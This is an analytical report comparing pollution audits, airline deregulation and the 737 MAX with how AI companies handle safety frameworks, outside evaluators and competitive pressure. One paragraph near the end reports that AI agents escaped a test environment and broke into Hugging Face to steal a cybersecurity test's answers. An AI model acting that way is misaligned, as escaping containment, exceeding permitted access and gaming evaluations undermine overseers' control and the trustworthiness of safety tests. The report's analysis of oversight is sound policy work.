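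Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to run a two-year experiment on 473 plants. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others entered a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $960, enough to cover the real cost of the work.
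3. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between about $740 and $1,120 per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up.

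Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants they were assigned to than at the plants that hired them. The improvement therefore came mainly from the new incentives rather than replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four. Auditors in the new system reported more pollution from the start, so some combination of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements had an effect before the accuracy bonus was introduced. When accuracy began to affect their pay in the second year, their reported readings rose by another 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although something else could have changed at the same time.

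Duflo and colleagues argue that the first three changes would have much less effect separately. A higher fee alone wouldn't stop an auditor from keeping the money and inventing the readings. If engineers repeated some measurements but plants still chose their auditors, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. Random assignment alone wouldn't help if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking any measurements.

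More frequent government inspections achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a separate report on the project by the same team, describes raising inspections at some plants from two to four a year. Inspectors recorded more violations, but preliminary results showed no significant drop in pollution. The researchers think this is because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty.

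Even accurate audits might have changed little if the regulator had been unwilling to punish the worst polluters. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants at least once.

### How AI companies choose their reviewers

Most customers can't judge how safe an AI model is, and developers rely partly on outside evaluators whom they choose themselves. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks from its models every three to six months. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires Anthropic to have an outside organization review the report if it both covers a model that Anthropic thinks can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and, in its public version, leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the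 company and elects some of its directors, can also request a review.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the Trust must approve them. They need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. Anthropic also rules out organizations whose income and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. This rule addresses the problem that made New York's stations lenient, which was the fear of losing customers. But the policy doesn't specify who pays the reviewers or how much.

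Reviewers get a nearly complete report, redacted only where Anthropic needs to for legal reasons. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, and they can criticize the company freely as long as they don't reveal confidential information. But the policy entitles them only to the report, not to the models. A reviewer could spot weak reasoning or a missing test but might not notice a wrong test result, much as someone who only read the Gujarat audits couldn't have known that the readings were false.

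In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund discuss the February 2026 version, which predates the Trust's ability to request a review. They thought its conditions for outside review were too narrow and that Anthropic would largely be "grading its own homework". Anthropic's defense is that no well-established organizations do this work, but Williams and Freund think Anthropic could help change that by committing to work with outside reviewers.

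OpenAI is more open about paying outside testers. In November 2025, it said that it offers them money or free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the results. That removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but testers may still hope to be hired again. Suppose a tester earns $200,000 per project and has a 90% chance of another one after a favorable report but a 60% chance after a critical one. A critical report then costs the tester $60,000 in expected income.

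METR, a nonprofit that tests models from several developers, takes no payment from them for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. It still needs their cooperation to test a model before release, so a developer that disliked its findings could stop giving it early access.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | What the inspector examines |
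|---|---|---|---|
| New York emission tests | The car owner | The car owner | The car |
| Gujarat's old system | The plant | The plant | Emissions, often without full measurements |
| Gujarat's new system | Random assignment | A central fund | Emissions, with a fifth of measurements repeated |
| Anthropic's outside review | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Not specified | Anthropic's risk report |
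| OpenAI's outside testing | OpenAI | OpenAI, if the tester accepts payment | Models and OpenAI's own evidence |

OpenAI's arrangement most resembles Gujarat's old system, because the company chooses its own inspector and usually offers to pay. Anthropic's is somewhere between the old and new systems. The Trust's approval makes it harder to pick a lenient reviewer, but it is a weaker safeguard than random assignment, and nobody routinely repeats the reviewer's work. This doesn't show that AI evaluators are dishonest. They may care more about their reputations than a garage does, and researchers haven't yet compared the evaluators' findings with an independent check, as engineers did in Gujarat.

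AI also has a partial safeguard that Gujarat's plants lacked. Once a company releases a model, anyone with access can test it without the company's invitation. Similarly, Moody's and S&P rate almost every American corporate bond whether or not the issuer pays, so it is hard for a company to avoid a low rating by not hiring the agency that would give it. But outsiders can't test a model that a company uses only internally.

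If AI companies come to rely on evaluators they pay, adding more evaluators could make the problem worse by giving each company more chances to find a lenient one. A state that requires independent audits, as Illinois will from 2028, could instead collect fees from every large developer, assign qualified auditors at random and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. This would be harder than in Gujarat, where dozens of firms could take the same standard measurements. Few organizations can evaluate the most advanced models, and they don't yet agree on how to measure whether a model is safe.

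## Why airline competition mostly did not reduce safety, and where it did

Airline passengers can't judge safety any better than patients can judge a pill. They can compare fares and legroom, but they can't see how well an airline maintains its engines. If hidden quality were enough to cause a race to the bottom, American airlines should have had one after 1978, when Congress let them compete on price.

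Until then, the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, had set fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. The Airline Deregulation Act phased out those controls but left safety with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses airlines and pilots and approves aircraft designs. Deregulation therefore tested what happens when price competition increases while safety regulation stays in place. It can't show what airlines would have done without that regulation.

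### Accidents before and after 1978

Critics expected airlines to cut spending on maintenance and training. They also worried about inexperienced new airlines, and about small commuter planes replacing jets on quiet routes. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* quotes the attorney Paul Stephen Dempsey, who was still warning in 1990 of price competition's "deleterious effect upon carrier safety".

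The accident record looked much better than that. Rose (1991) reports in *Fear of Flying?* that airlines had 54% fewer accidents per million flights in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. The chance of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. If airlines were neglecting maintenance, accidents that began with an equipment failure should have become more common, but among established airlines they fell by 71%. The economist Mark Kennet followed 42 jet engines and found that airlines waited longer between overhauls after 1978, but that the engines were no more likely to shut down.

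A fall in accidents after deregulation doesn't show that competition left safety unharmed, because flying had already been getting safer for decades. Suppose the accident rate was 10 at deregulation and had been falling by 8% a year. If that trend had continued, the rate would have been 4.3 ten years later. If it was actually 5, the rate would have halved but still be about 15% higher than on the earlier trend.

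Rose compared accident rates after deregulation with the earlier trend and found no clear break. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, got the same result with data up to 1996. But Savage also projected the 1960–1978 trend forward, leaving out the slower progress of the 1950s. Accidents per flight stopped falling around 1980 and ended up well above that projection.

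Savage thinks the main reason is that technology did not advance. Jets and better air traffic control had brought large safety gains in the 1960s, and in 1996 airlines were still flying many of the same models. Competition might have delayed better technology, but Savage thinks that is unlikely.

Savage still estimates that deregulation caused 9 to 12 extra aviation deaths a year. It also saved 200 to 300 lives a year on the roads, because lower fares led people to fly instead of drive. Deregulation therefore reduced travel deaths overall, but that isn't evidence that airlines were as careful as before.

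### New airlines and commuter airlines

The strongest evidence of harm concerns airlines that entered the jet market after deregulation. Barnett and Higgins (1989) found in *Airline Safety* that passengers on these new airlines had twelve times the death risk per flight of passengers on the established trunk airlines, which flew the main routes. This cut the recent improvement in safety by nearly half. But only 3 of the 19 new airlines had a fatal accident, and each had one, so one crash more or less would change the estimated risk considerably.

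The new airlines didn't have more accidents overall. Rose cites William Evans's finding that they had fewer than half as many accidents per flight as comparable established airlines, perhaps because the FAA watched them more closely. A later group of new airlines, which Savage studied in the early 1990s, did worse than the established ones. It included ValuJet, a discount airline that suspended operations in 1996 after one of its planes caught fire and crashed near Miami, and after reports of poor maintenance.

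Commuter airlines became much safer after 1978, when the FAA tightened their rules on pilot training, maintenance and equipment. Their passenger death rate more than halved between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Rose credits the new rules, while Savage gives more credit to the larger turboprop planes that growing traffic required. These explanations are hard to separate because both changes happened at about the same time. The commuter airlines that flew as partners of Allegheny Airlines had already matched the jets' safety record in the 1970s, so the others could probably have been safer too.

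### Rose's test of profits and accidents

Price competition could also make an airline less safe by leaving it short of money. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this with data on 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986, using this model:

expected accidents = number of flights × e^(b × last year's profit margin + other factors)

The profit margin is operating profit as a share of revenue. The other factors include average flight length and the airline's experience. A negative b means airlines have fewer accidents after profitable years. Rose estimated b at about −0.97, so an airline whose margin rose from 5% to 10% could expect about 5% fewer accidents the following year.

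The link between profits and safety was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, so it can't be due to some airlines always having managers who are better at both making money and avoiding accidents.

Rose also looked at incidents, which are dangerous events that stop short of an accident, such as two planes nearly colliding. Comparing airlines with their own records gives these effects for a margin 5 percentage points higher:

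| Size of airline | Accidents | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 13% fewer | 19% fewer |
| Medium | 9% fewer | 13% fewer |
| Large | 3% fewer, not statistically significant | 4% more |

The accident data are too sparse to show for certain that airline size matters, but the incident data show it clearly. However, airlines decide which incidents to report, and a careful airline may report more of them. If struggling airlines hide incidents, low profits affect small airlines even more than the table suggests.

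Rose suggests several reasons why a bad financial year affects safety less at large airlines. They can borrow more easily, the public knows more about them, and the FAA may inspect them more closely. The study left out commuter airlines for lack of financial data, although their safety may be affected the most.

### What later studies found

Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* reports that a study of American airlines from 1980 to 2002 found nearly the same pattern as Rose. Low profits were linked to accidents at regional airlines, but not significantly at major airlines. A Canadian study found the opposite for small airlines, which had more accidents when their margins were higher. It also found that they had fewer accidents when they spent more on maintenance. Small airlines that skimp on maintenance may therefore look profitable for a while, which would explain the first result.

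Peter Madsen, a management professor at BYU, studied data on 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The university reports that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Managers who are close to a profit target may be more tempted to make small cuts than managers who have no hope of reaching it. If so, ordinary pressure to meet a target could be more dangerous than a financial crisis.

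*Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) used fuel prices to study pressure that affects the whole industry at once. A 10% rise in fuel prices led to about 8% to 9% more accidents and serious incidents three months later. The typical month had five, so this is roughly one more every two months. Airlines also broke more workplace safety rules when fuel prices rose, which suggests that managers were cutting corners. More competition between airlines was also weakly associated with more accidents.

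Sleiman (2021), in *Aviation Economics*, found a much larger effect of competition. Among accidents, a typical increase in that month's competition was associated with more than five times the odds of injury. This estimate is hard to believe because the measure of competition treats the whole country as one market and changed only slightly from month to month. The finding also does not show whether competition makes accidents more frequent.

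These studies make it likely that financial pressure harms safety somewhat, especially at smaller airlines. But the harm was small compared with the long-term improvement in safety. The Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020) reports 71 fatal accidents on American passenger and cargo airlines in 1983–2000 and 23 in 2001–17.

### Why crashes are bad business

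Savage points out that an airline can lose money by spending too little on safety, even if passengers never notice. A crash destroys an expensive aircraft, raises insurance costs and drives away some customers. For each flight, the airline therefore faces

expected cost = spending on prevention + chance of a crash × cost of a crash.

Suppose a crash costs the airline $500 million, while the cost to everyone, including the passengers, is $2.5 billion.

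| Prevention per flight | Chance of a crash | Airline's expected cost | Everyone's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 1 million | $600 | $2,600 |
| $300 | 1 in 5 million | $400 | $800 |
| $500 | 1 in 10 million | $550 | $750 |

An airline that considers only its own costs spends $300 on safety, so it doesn't choose the lowest level. Society would prefer $500, but the airline will spend that much only if passengers pay extra for safety or a regulator requires it.

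An airline close to bankruptcy might choose to spend less. If it expects to bear only a tenth of the cost of a crash, its expected cost per flight is $150 if it spends $100 on safety and $310 if it spends $300. This may partly explain why low profits seem to matter more at small airlines.

Passengers punish airlines for crashes, but not for long. After deregulation, an airline that had a fatal crash lost the equivalent of about 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, though that estimate is uncertain. When a DC-10 crashed in Sioux City in 1989, about one in three travelers who would normally have chosen a DC-10 avoided it for the next two weeks, but bookings were nearly back to normal within eight weeks. Savage thinks passengers can recognize a notorious airline but can't tell most of the others apart.

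Insurers know more and remember longer. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found that after a crash caused by pilot error, an airline's extra liability premiums over the next five years added up to about 90% of one year's premium. The airline's market value fell by $22 million to $31 million in 1990 dollars. If such a crash killed 100 people, the airline's shareholders would lose at most about $310,000 per death, beyond what the insurance covered. This gives airlines some incentive to be careful, but probably not enough by itself.

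Crashes also attract heavy press coverage. In the year to September 1989, *The New York Times* ran 51 front-page stories about the dangers of commercial jets and 7 about cancer. Even if passengers soon return, this coverage gives politicians and regulators a reason to act.

### How one airline's accident protects the others

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It is independent of the FAA, so it can criticize the regulator as well as the airline. It publishes what went wrong and recommends changes, though it can't order anyone to make them. A crash at one airline can therefore lead others to fix the same problem.

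Airlines also learn from mistakes that hurt nobody. Pilots, controllers and other workers can report safety problems anonymously without risking punishment, according to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025). Analysts combine these reports with other data and look for patterns that might lead to an accident. For example, if a confusing runway sign caused one harmless mistake a year at each of ten airlines, an airline that saw only its own report might ignore the problem, but airlines that shared reports would see all ten mistakes.

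Airlines give up little by sharing this information, because they rarely advertise themselves as safer than their rivals. Doing so might scare people away from flying. One airline's crash can also hurt the others. Savage cites a study in Taiwan that found a crash temporarily reduced demand for rival airlines by about 5%.

The FAA also has to certify a new aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and it can withdraw that approval. In May 1979, an engine separated from an American Airlines DC-10 as it took off from Chicago, and 273 people died. McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, lost about 10% of its market value in the first four days after the crash. It lost another 10% when the FAA grounded every U.S. DC-10. Passengers didn't noticeably avoid the plane once it returned to service, so investors may have worried more about what the FAA would do than about losing customers.

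Manufacturers also need foreign regulators to accept their planes. An aircraft that only American airlines could fly would lose much of its market, so a strict foreign regulator can raise standards much as California did for cars. But foreign regulators save work by relying heavily on the regulator in the manufacturer's home country and checking selected features themselves. This works well only if the home regulator has been thorough.

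Airline safety can vary much more between countries than within one country. Savage cites data from 2000 to 2007 in which the death risk per flight was about 1 in 14 million on airlines from rich countries and 1 in 800,000 on airlines from the least safe group of developing countries. Differences within each group were not statistically significant. Weaker oversight probably explains part of this gap, although poorer countries also have higher risks of many other kinds.

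### The Boeing 737 MAX

The clearest case of competition contributing to a disaster involves aircraft manufacturers rather than airlines. In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new plane to replace its 737, but that would have taken years longer than fitting the 737 with new engines. In July 2011, American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy 260 planes from Airbus, along with 100 re-engined 737s that Boeing had not yet formally decided to build. Boeing's board approved the re-engined plane, the 737 MAX, the following month.

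The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines higher and farther forward. Their position made the nose rise too easily in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically.

Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX after a short computer course. Training in a simulator would have cost airlines time and money, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required it. Boeing later made MCAS about four times as powerful, but the FAA officials who decided on pilot training didn't know this. They agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

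MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018, a faulty reading on a Lion Air flight made the software push the nose down repeatedly until the plane crashed into the sea off Indonesia. The same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Aviation's system for learning from accidents partly worked after the first crash. FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. But the FAA thought a warning to pilots would be enough while Boeing prepared a repair, so it let the planes keep flying. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later. European regulators then reviewed the repaired plane themselves instead of relying on the FAA's approval.

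### Competition or bad management?

Official inquiries gave competition with Airbus very different weight:

| Inquiry | Role of competition | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian accident investigators, 2019 | Not among the nine contributing factors | MCAS's design, missing information for pilots, a badly calibrated sensor, and maintenance and crew errors |
| Joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, 2019 | Not a main finding, though it saw signs of undue pressure on Boeing staff who did certification work | Poor communication about MCAS and too little FAA expertise and involvement |
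| Majority staff of the House transportation committee, 2020 | A major cause of pressure to cut costs and keep to the schedule | Concealment by Boeing, faulty assumptions about pilots, and weak FAA oversight |

The House staff and the joint review both criticized how the FAA delegated its work. The FAA lets selected Boeing employees check parts of a design on its behalf, which saves the government from hiring thousands of engineers. But Boeing pays these employees, so they have some of the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors. Sleiman also concludes that the FAA delegated too much. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary disagreed in 2020 and judged the system sound. Congress nevertheless tightened it that year, partly by giving the FAA more control over which employees could do this work.

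Competition explains Boeing's hurry and its wish to avoid new pilot training, but not why MCAS used only one sensor when the plane already had two, which the repaired software compares. Airbus had no similar disaster with the A320neo, although that plane's design made larger engines easier to fit.

The MAX also doesn't fit the strict definition of a race to the bottom, because Airbus put pressure on Boeing by offering a more efficient plane, not by lowering its safety standards. The case is more like that of the hurried protein structures, where scientists stopped work too soon because they feared losing to a rival.

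### The 2024 door plug

Boeing lost more than $20 billion because of the 737 MAX crashes, and its chief executive lost his job. But on January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 after takeoff from Portland, Oregon, though nobody died. Boeing factory workers had removed the panel, called a door plug, to make a repair and left out four bolts when they put it back.

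In 2025, the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its factory workers properly, and said that weak FAA oversight had contributed. It did not name competition with Airbus as a cause. Too little competition may have weakened the market's response, because an airline that no longer trusted Boeing might wait years for a plane from Airbus, which already had thousands of orders to fill.

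After the door plug failure, the FAA stopped Boeing from building more than 38 MAX planes a month. The limit removed much of the reward for rushing, because Boeing couldn't sell extra planes by working faster. In autumn 2025, the FAA raised the limit to 42 and let Boeing resume some of the final safety checks on new planes, which the agency had been doing itself since 2019.

Some of the main dangers in American aviation in 2026 have little to do with competition. AirlineRatings' *US aviation safety under scrutiny* counts 19 serious runway incursions since 2023, in which an aircraft or vehicle was wrongly on a runway. Many involved conflicting instructions and overworked staff, and the FAA, a government agency, runs most American air traffic control.

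### Artificial intelligence in aircraft

In 2020, Will Hunt interviewed people in aviation to find out whether competition was pushing companies to adopt AI too quickly. He found little evidence of a race to the bottom and some evidence of a slow race to the top, as companies and regulators worked together on standards. Gupta (2020), in a summary of *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, writes that the industry took a measured approach, trying AI first in uses where a failure wouldn't endanger a flight.

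Hunt's interviews predate today's AI systems, and people in aviation have reason to describe their industry as careful. The industry may also have been slow to adopt AI because existing rules left it little choice. Under aviation software standards, engineers are expected to trace a program's behavior to written requirements, which is difficult with a neural network because it learns its behavior from data.

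Regulators have since started to adapt those rules. In 2024, the FAA published a plan that separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use. The first kind is easier to certify because its behavior stays fixed after testing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance the same year on AI that assists people or works alongside them, and proposed more formal guidance in 2025. Both agencies started with limited uses and left the most autonomous systems for later.

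Airlines have a strong financial incentive to automate, since they could fly with fewer pilots. But in 2025 EASA concluded that letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise, while the other rested, could not yet be shown to be as safe as having two at the controls. No airline can gain an advantage by ignoring that decision on European flights, so competition gives airlines a reason to improve the technology instead.

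### What aviation adds to the six assumptions

Aviation offers the most evidence on the assumption that there is no effective safety floor. Deregulation made airlines compete harder on price, but the FAA could still ground them, and most remained safe. Their record is therefore weak evidence that an industry without such a regulator would stay safe. The 737 MAX shows that a safety floor can fail when the regulator depends on a company for information about its own product.

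The more cautious choice, an entirely new plane, would have taken Boeing longer. But Boeing launched the MAX after the A320neo and still sold thousands, so launching second didn't lose it most of its potential sales. It could have withstood more delay than its managers seem to have believed.

The market rewarded safety somewhat, mainly through insurers and the cost of losing a plane. Airlines bore part of the harm from accidents, so they had a reason to be careful even when passengers weren't paying attention. AI developers might have less of this incentive if their systems mostly harm other people, and they may not have a long series of visible, limited accidents to learn from.

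## What AI companies and experimental subjects do under competition

Boeing's managers hurried the 737 MAX because they feared losing sales to Airbus, and many people at AI companies say they are in a similar position. As with states and countries, we can test for a race to the bottom by asking whether one company raised or lowered its safety standards because a rival had changed its own. About a dozen companies and three years of published policies are too little data for a regression, so the evidence consists of a few cases.

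### How safety frameworks spread

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what safeguards it will apply. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards.

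When it announced the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped to start a race to the top. It considers this part of the plan a success because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. By early 2026, 11 other companies had frameworks, according to Williams and Freund, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU had drawn on them.

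Rivals' written safety standards clearly rose after Anthropic's did, but governments were also asking companies for such standards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. A company that published one in early 2025 may have been keeping that promise rather than responding to Anthropic. OpenAI's framework is a better example of a response to a rival because it came before the Seoul promise, although the British government had already asked leading developers for their safety policies in 2023.

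A count of safety frameworks, like the count of European pollution limits, treats a first framework as a rise in standards, however weak it is. The safeguards themselves are better evidence. In May 2025, Anthropic activated a stricter level of protection, called ASL-3, for its most capable models. It includes classifiers, automatic filters that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic reports that some other companies now use similar filters against biological weapons, though it has an interest in taking credit for this. Most customers gain little from the filters, so customer demand probably doesn't explain why other companies adopted them.

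### Clauses that let a company follow its rivals down

Some frameworks also contain a competitor clause, which makes the company's safeguards depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's first policy had a very narrow one. It allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, went much further than the first by allowing the company to lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also press the U.S. government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

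OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer.

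OpenAI's clause is asymmetric, as expected in a race to the bottom. It lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards when a rival is laxer but doesn't commit it to tightening them when a rival is stricter. But OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the rival, which limits how far standards could fall. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards that rate 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 but not to 3. If every other company had the same clause, they could all drop to about 4. One reckless developer could therefore lower the standard for the whole industry, but the careful companies couldn't keep undercutting each other.

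A clause like this shows only what a company is prepared to do, whereas the evidence on testing time concerns what a company has done. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine some of its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones, and that people familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

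Both accounts could be true. If the first one is, OpenAI behaved like the structural biologists who finished sooner when they expected a rival. The report is evidence that competition makes companies hurry, but not that OpenAI cut its testing because a rival had cut its own.

### What Anthropic gave up in 2026

Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. This implied it would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0 of the policy, released on February 24, 2026, removed that language.

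The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several of the most demanding safeguards moved to the second list, including security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic also dropped its promise that, once a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, it would prepare a full argument that the risks were acceptable.

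Anthropic's response to competition now depends on where its rivals stand. The table follows Williams and Freund's account of the two versions.

| Situation | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A rival has a more effective safeguard that costs about the same | No promise to match it | Anthropic makes a significant effort to match it |
| Other companies adopt the stronger safeguards that Anthropic recommends | Anthropic applies its own required safeguards | Anthropic adopts the stronger safeguards too |
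| Anthropic has a clear lead | Anthropic applies its own required safeguards | Anthropic adopts stronger safeguards |
| Rivals are close and laxer | Anthropic applies its required safeguards, but may lower them | Anthropic keeps its basic commitments, including ASL-3 protections |

In the first three situations, the new policy pushes Anthropic toward stronger safeguards. The fourth matters most for a race to the bottom. There, Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and lower them if rivals were lax, but it now starts with weaker ones and raises them if rivals raise theirs too or fall far enough behind.

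Suppose three companies each promise to adopt an expensive safeguard as soon as one of the others does. All three can keep their promises without ever adopting it. This is regulatory chill, and it describes version 3.0 better than a race to the bottom does, because Anthropic gave up safeguards it had promised for later but didn't lower any it already had.

Anthropic's main justification was that if it slowed down to build safeguards while others didn't, less careful companies could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. But it didn't point to a particular rival that had just become laxer, and it gave other reasons too. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had reached a dangerous level, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The federal government had become less interested in regulation. Some of the safeguards may also be impossible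 for one company to build alone. The research organization RAND considers security against the most capable foreign intelligence agencies "currently not possible" and thinks achieving it will probably require help from governments.

That last reason would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors. It also suggests why the race to the top got as far as it did. Anthropic found it could add the ASL-3 protections at a reasonable cost, and other companies copied some of them. The safeguards it stopped promising were the ones it expected to be very expensive.

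### Was the change worse than the alternative?

Williams and Freund, of the research institute GovAI, disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favorably. They worry mainly that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn public criticism and perhaps attention from regulators. Anthropic will probably draw less if it admits in a report that the risk is too high and explains why it is going ahead anyway. A pause would also have been a convincing signal that Anthropic thought the danger was real.

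However, Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. The old policy also gave the company a strong incentive to convince itself that a model wasn't dangerous yet, because concluding otherwise could have meant stopping work for months. They think an honest policy is better than a strict one that nobody will follow. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and the promise to match rivals' better safeguards.

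They add that if Anthropic believes no company can be careful alone, it should push harder for regulation. It could also have made more promises that don't depend on what rivals do, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would treat version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own policies. If a rival dropped an existing safeguard soon afterwards and cited Anthropic, that would be the clearest evidence yet of a race to the bottom in AI. A large developer could not easily drop a safeguard quietly, because California's law requires it to publish a justification for any material change to its framework. But a company could still apply its framework less strictly, much as American states can enforce a pollution law less strictly without rewriting it.

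### A pause at OpenAI and a call for a common brake

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes the pause as covering parts of OpenAI's frontier development.

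A leading company can therefore slow down without waiting for its rivals, at least for a while and after a frightening accident. But the pause doesn't seem to have set OpenAI back much, since it released a major new model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. Some outside experts thought the incident might have reached the "critical" level of risk, at which OpenAI's framework calls for halting development until the company has better controls. OpenAI hasn't confirmed whether it reached that level, which illustrates how much a voluntary framework depends on the company's judgment.

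A week after the disclosure, employees of several AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and that each company was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing progress.

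The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that many of the signers he had spoken to wanted the option to pause later, with a third party checking compliance, rather than a pause now.

The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures by early August. The launch-day list, saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Some employees may have withheld their names because they worried about how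 their employers would react, even though two of the largest employers endorsed the statement.

These people know the industry well, so the statement is good evidence that they believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma. It is weaker evidence that they are in one, because they may be overestimating what they would lose by coming second, as structural biologists did.

### Do the leaders want to protect their lead?

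Most of the companies that called for a slower race were leading it. In September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay with a three-part plan for regulating the industry, and Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to go public, and asks whether the industry should police itself.

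*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) summarizes the argument, and in it Karpf adds that Amodei wasn't concerned enough to delay the share sale. Karpf also objects to comparing METR, which would monitor Anthropic, to bank regulators. Bank regulators have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, a power METR lacks.

A common speed limit could help whoever is ahead when it starts. If one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and everyone agrees to advance at half speed, the rival needs a year to reach the leader's current position, and the leader has twice as long to sell the better product. Companies that release models for anyone to download might suffer more, depending on the rules. In the same month as *Pacing the Frontier*, Anthropic declined to sign an open letter supporting such models, though it said it had never advocated banning them. Chinese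 critics described the calls for a slowdown as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

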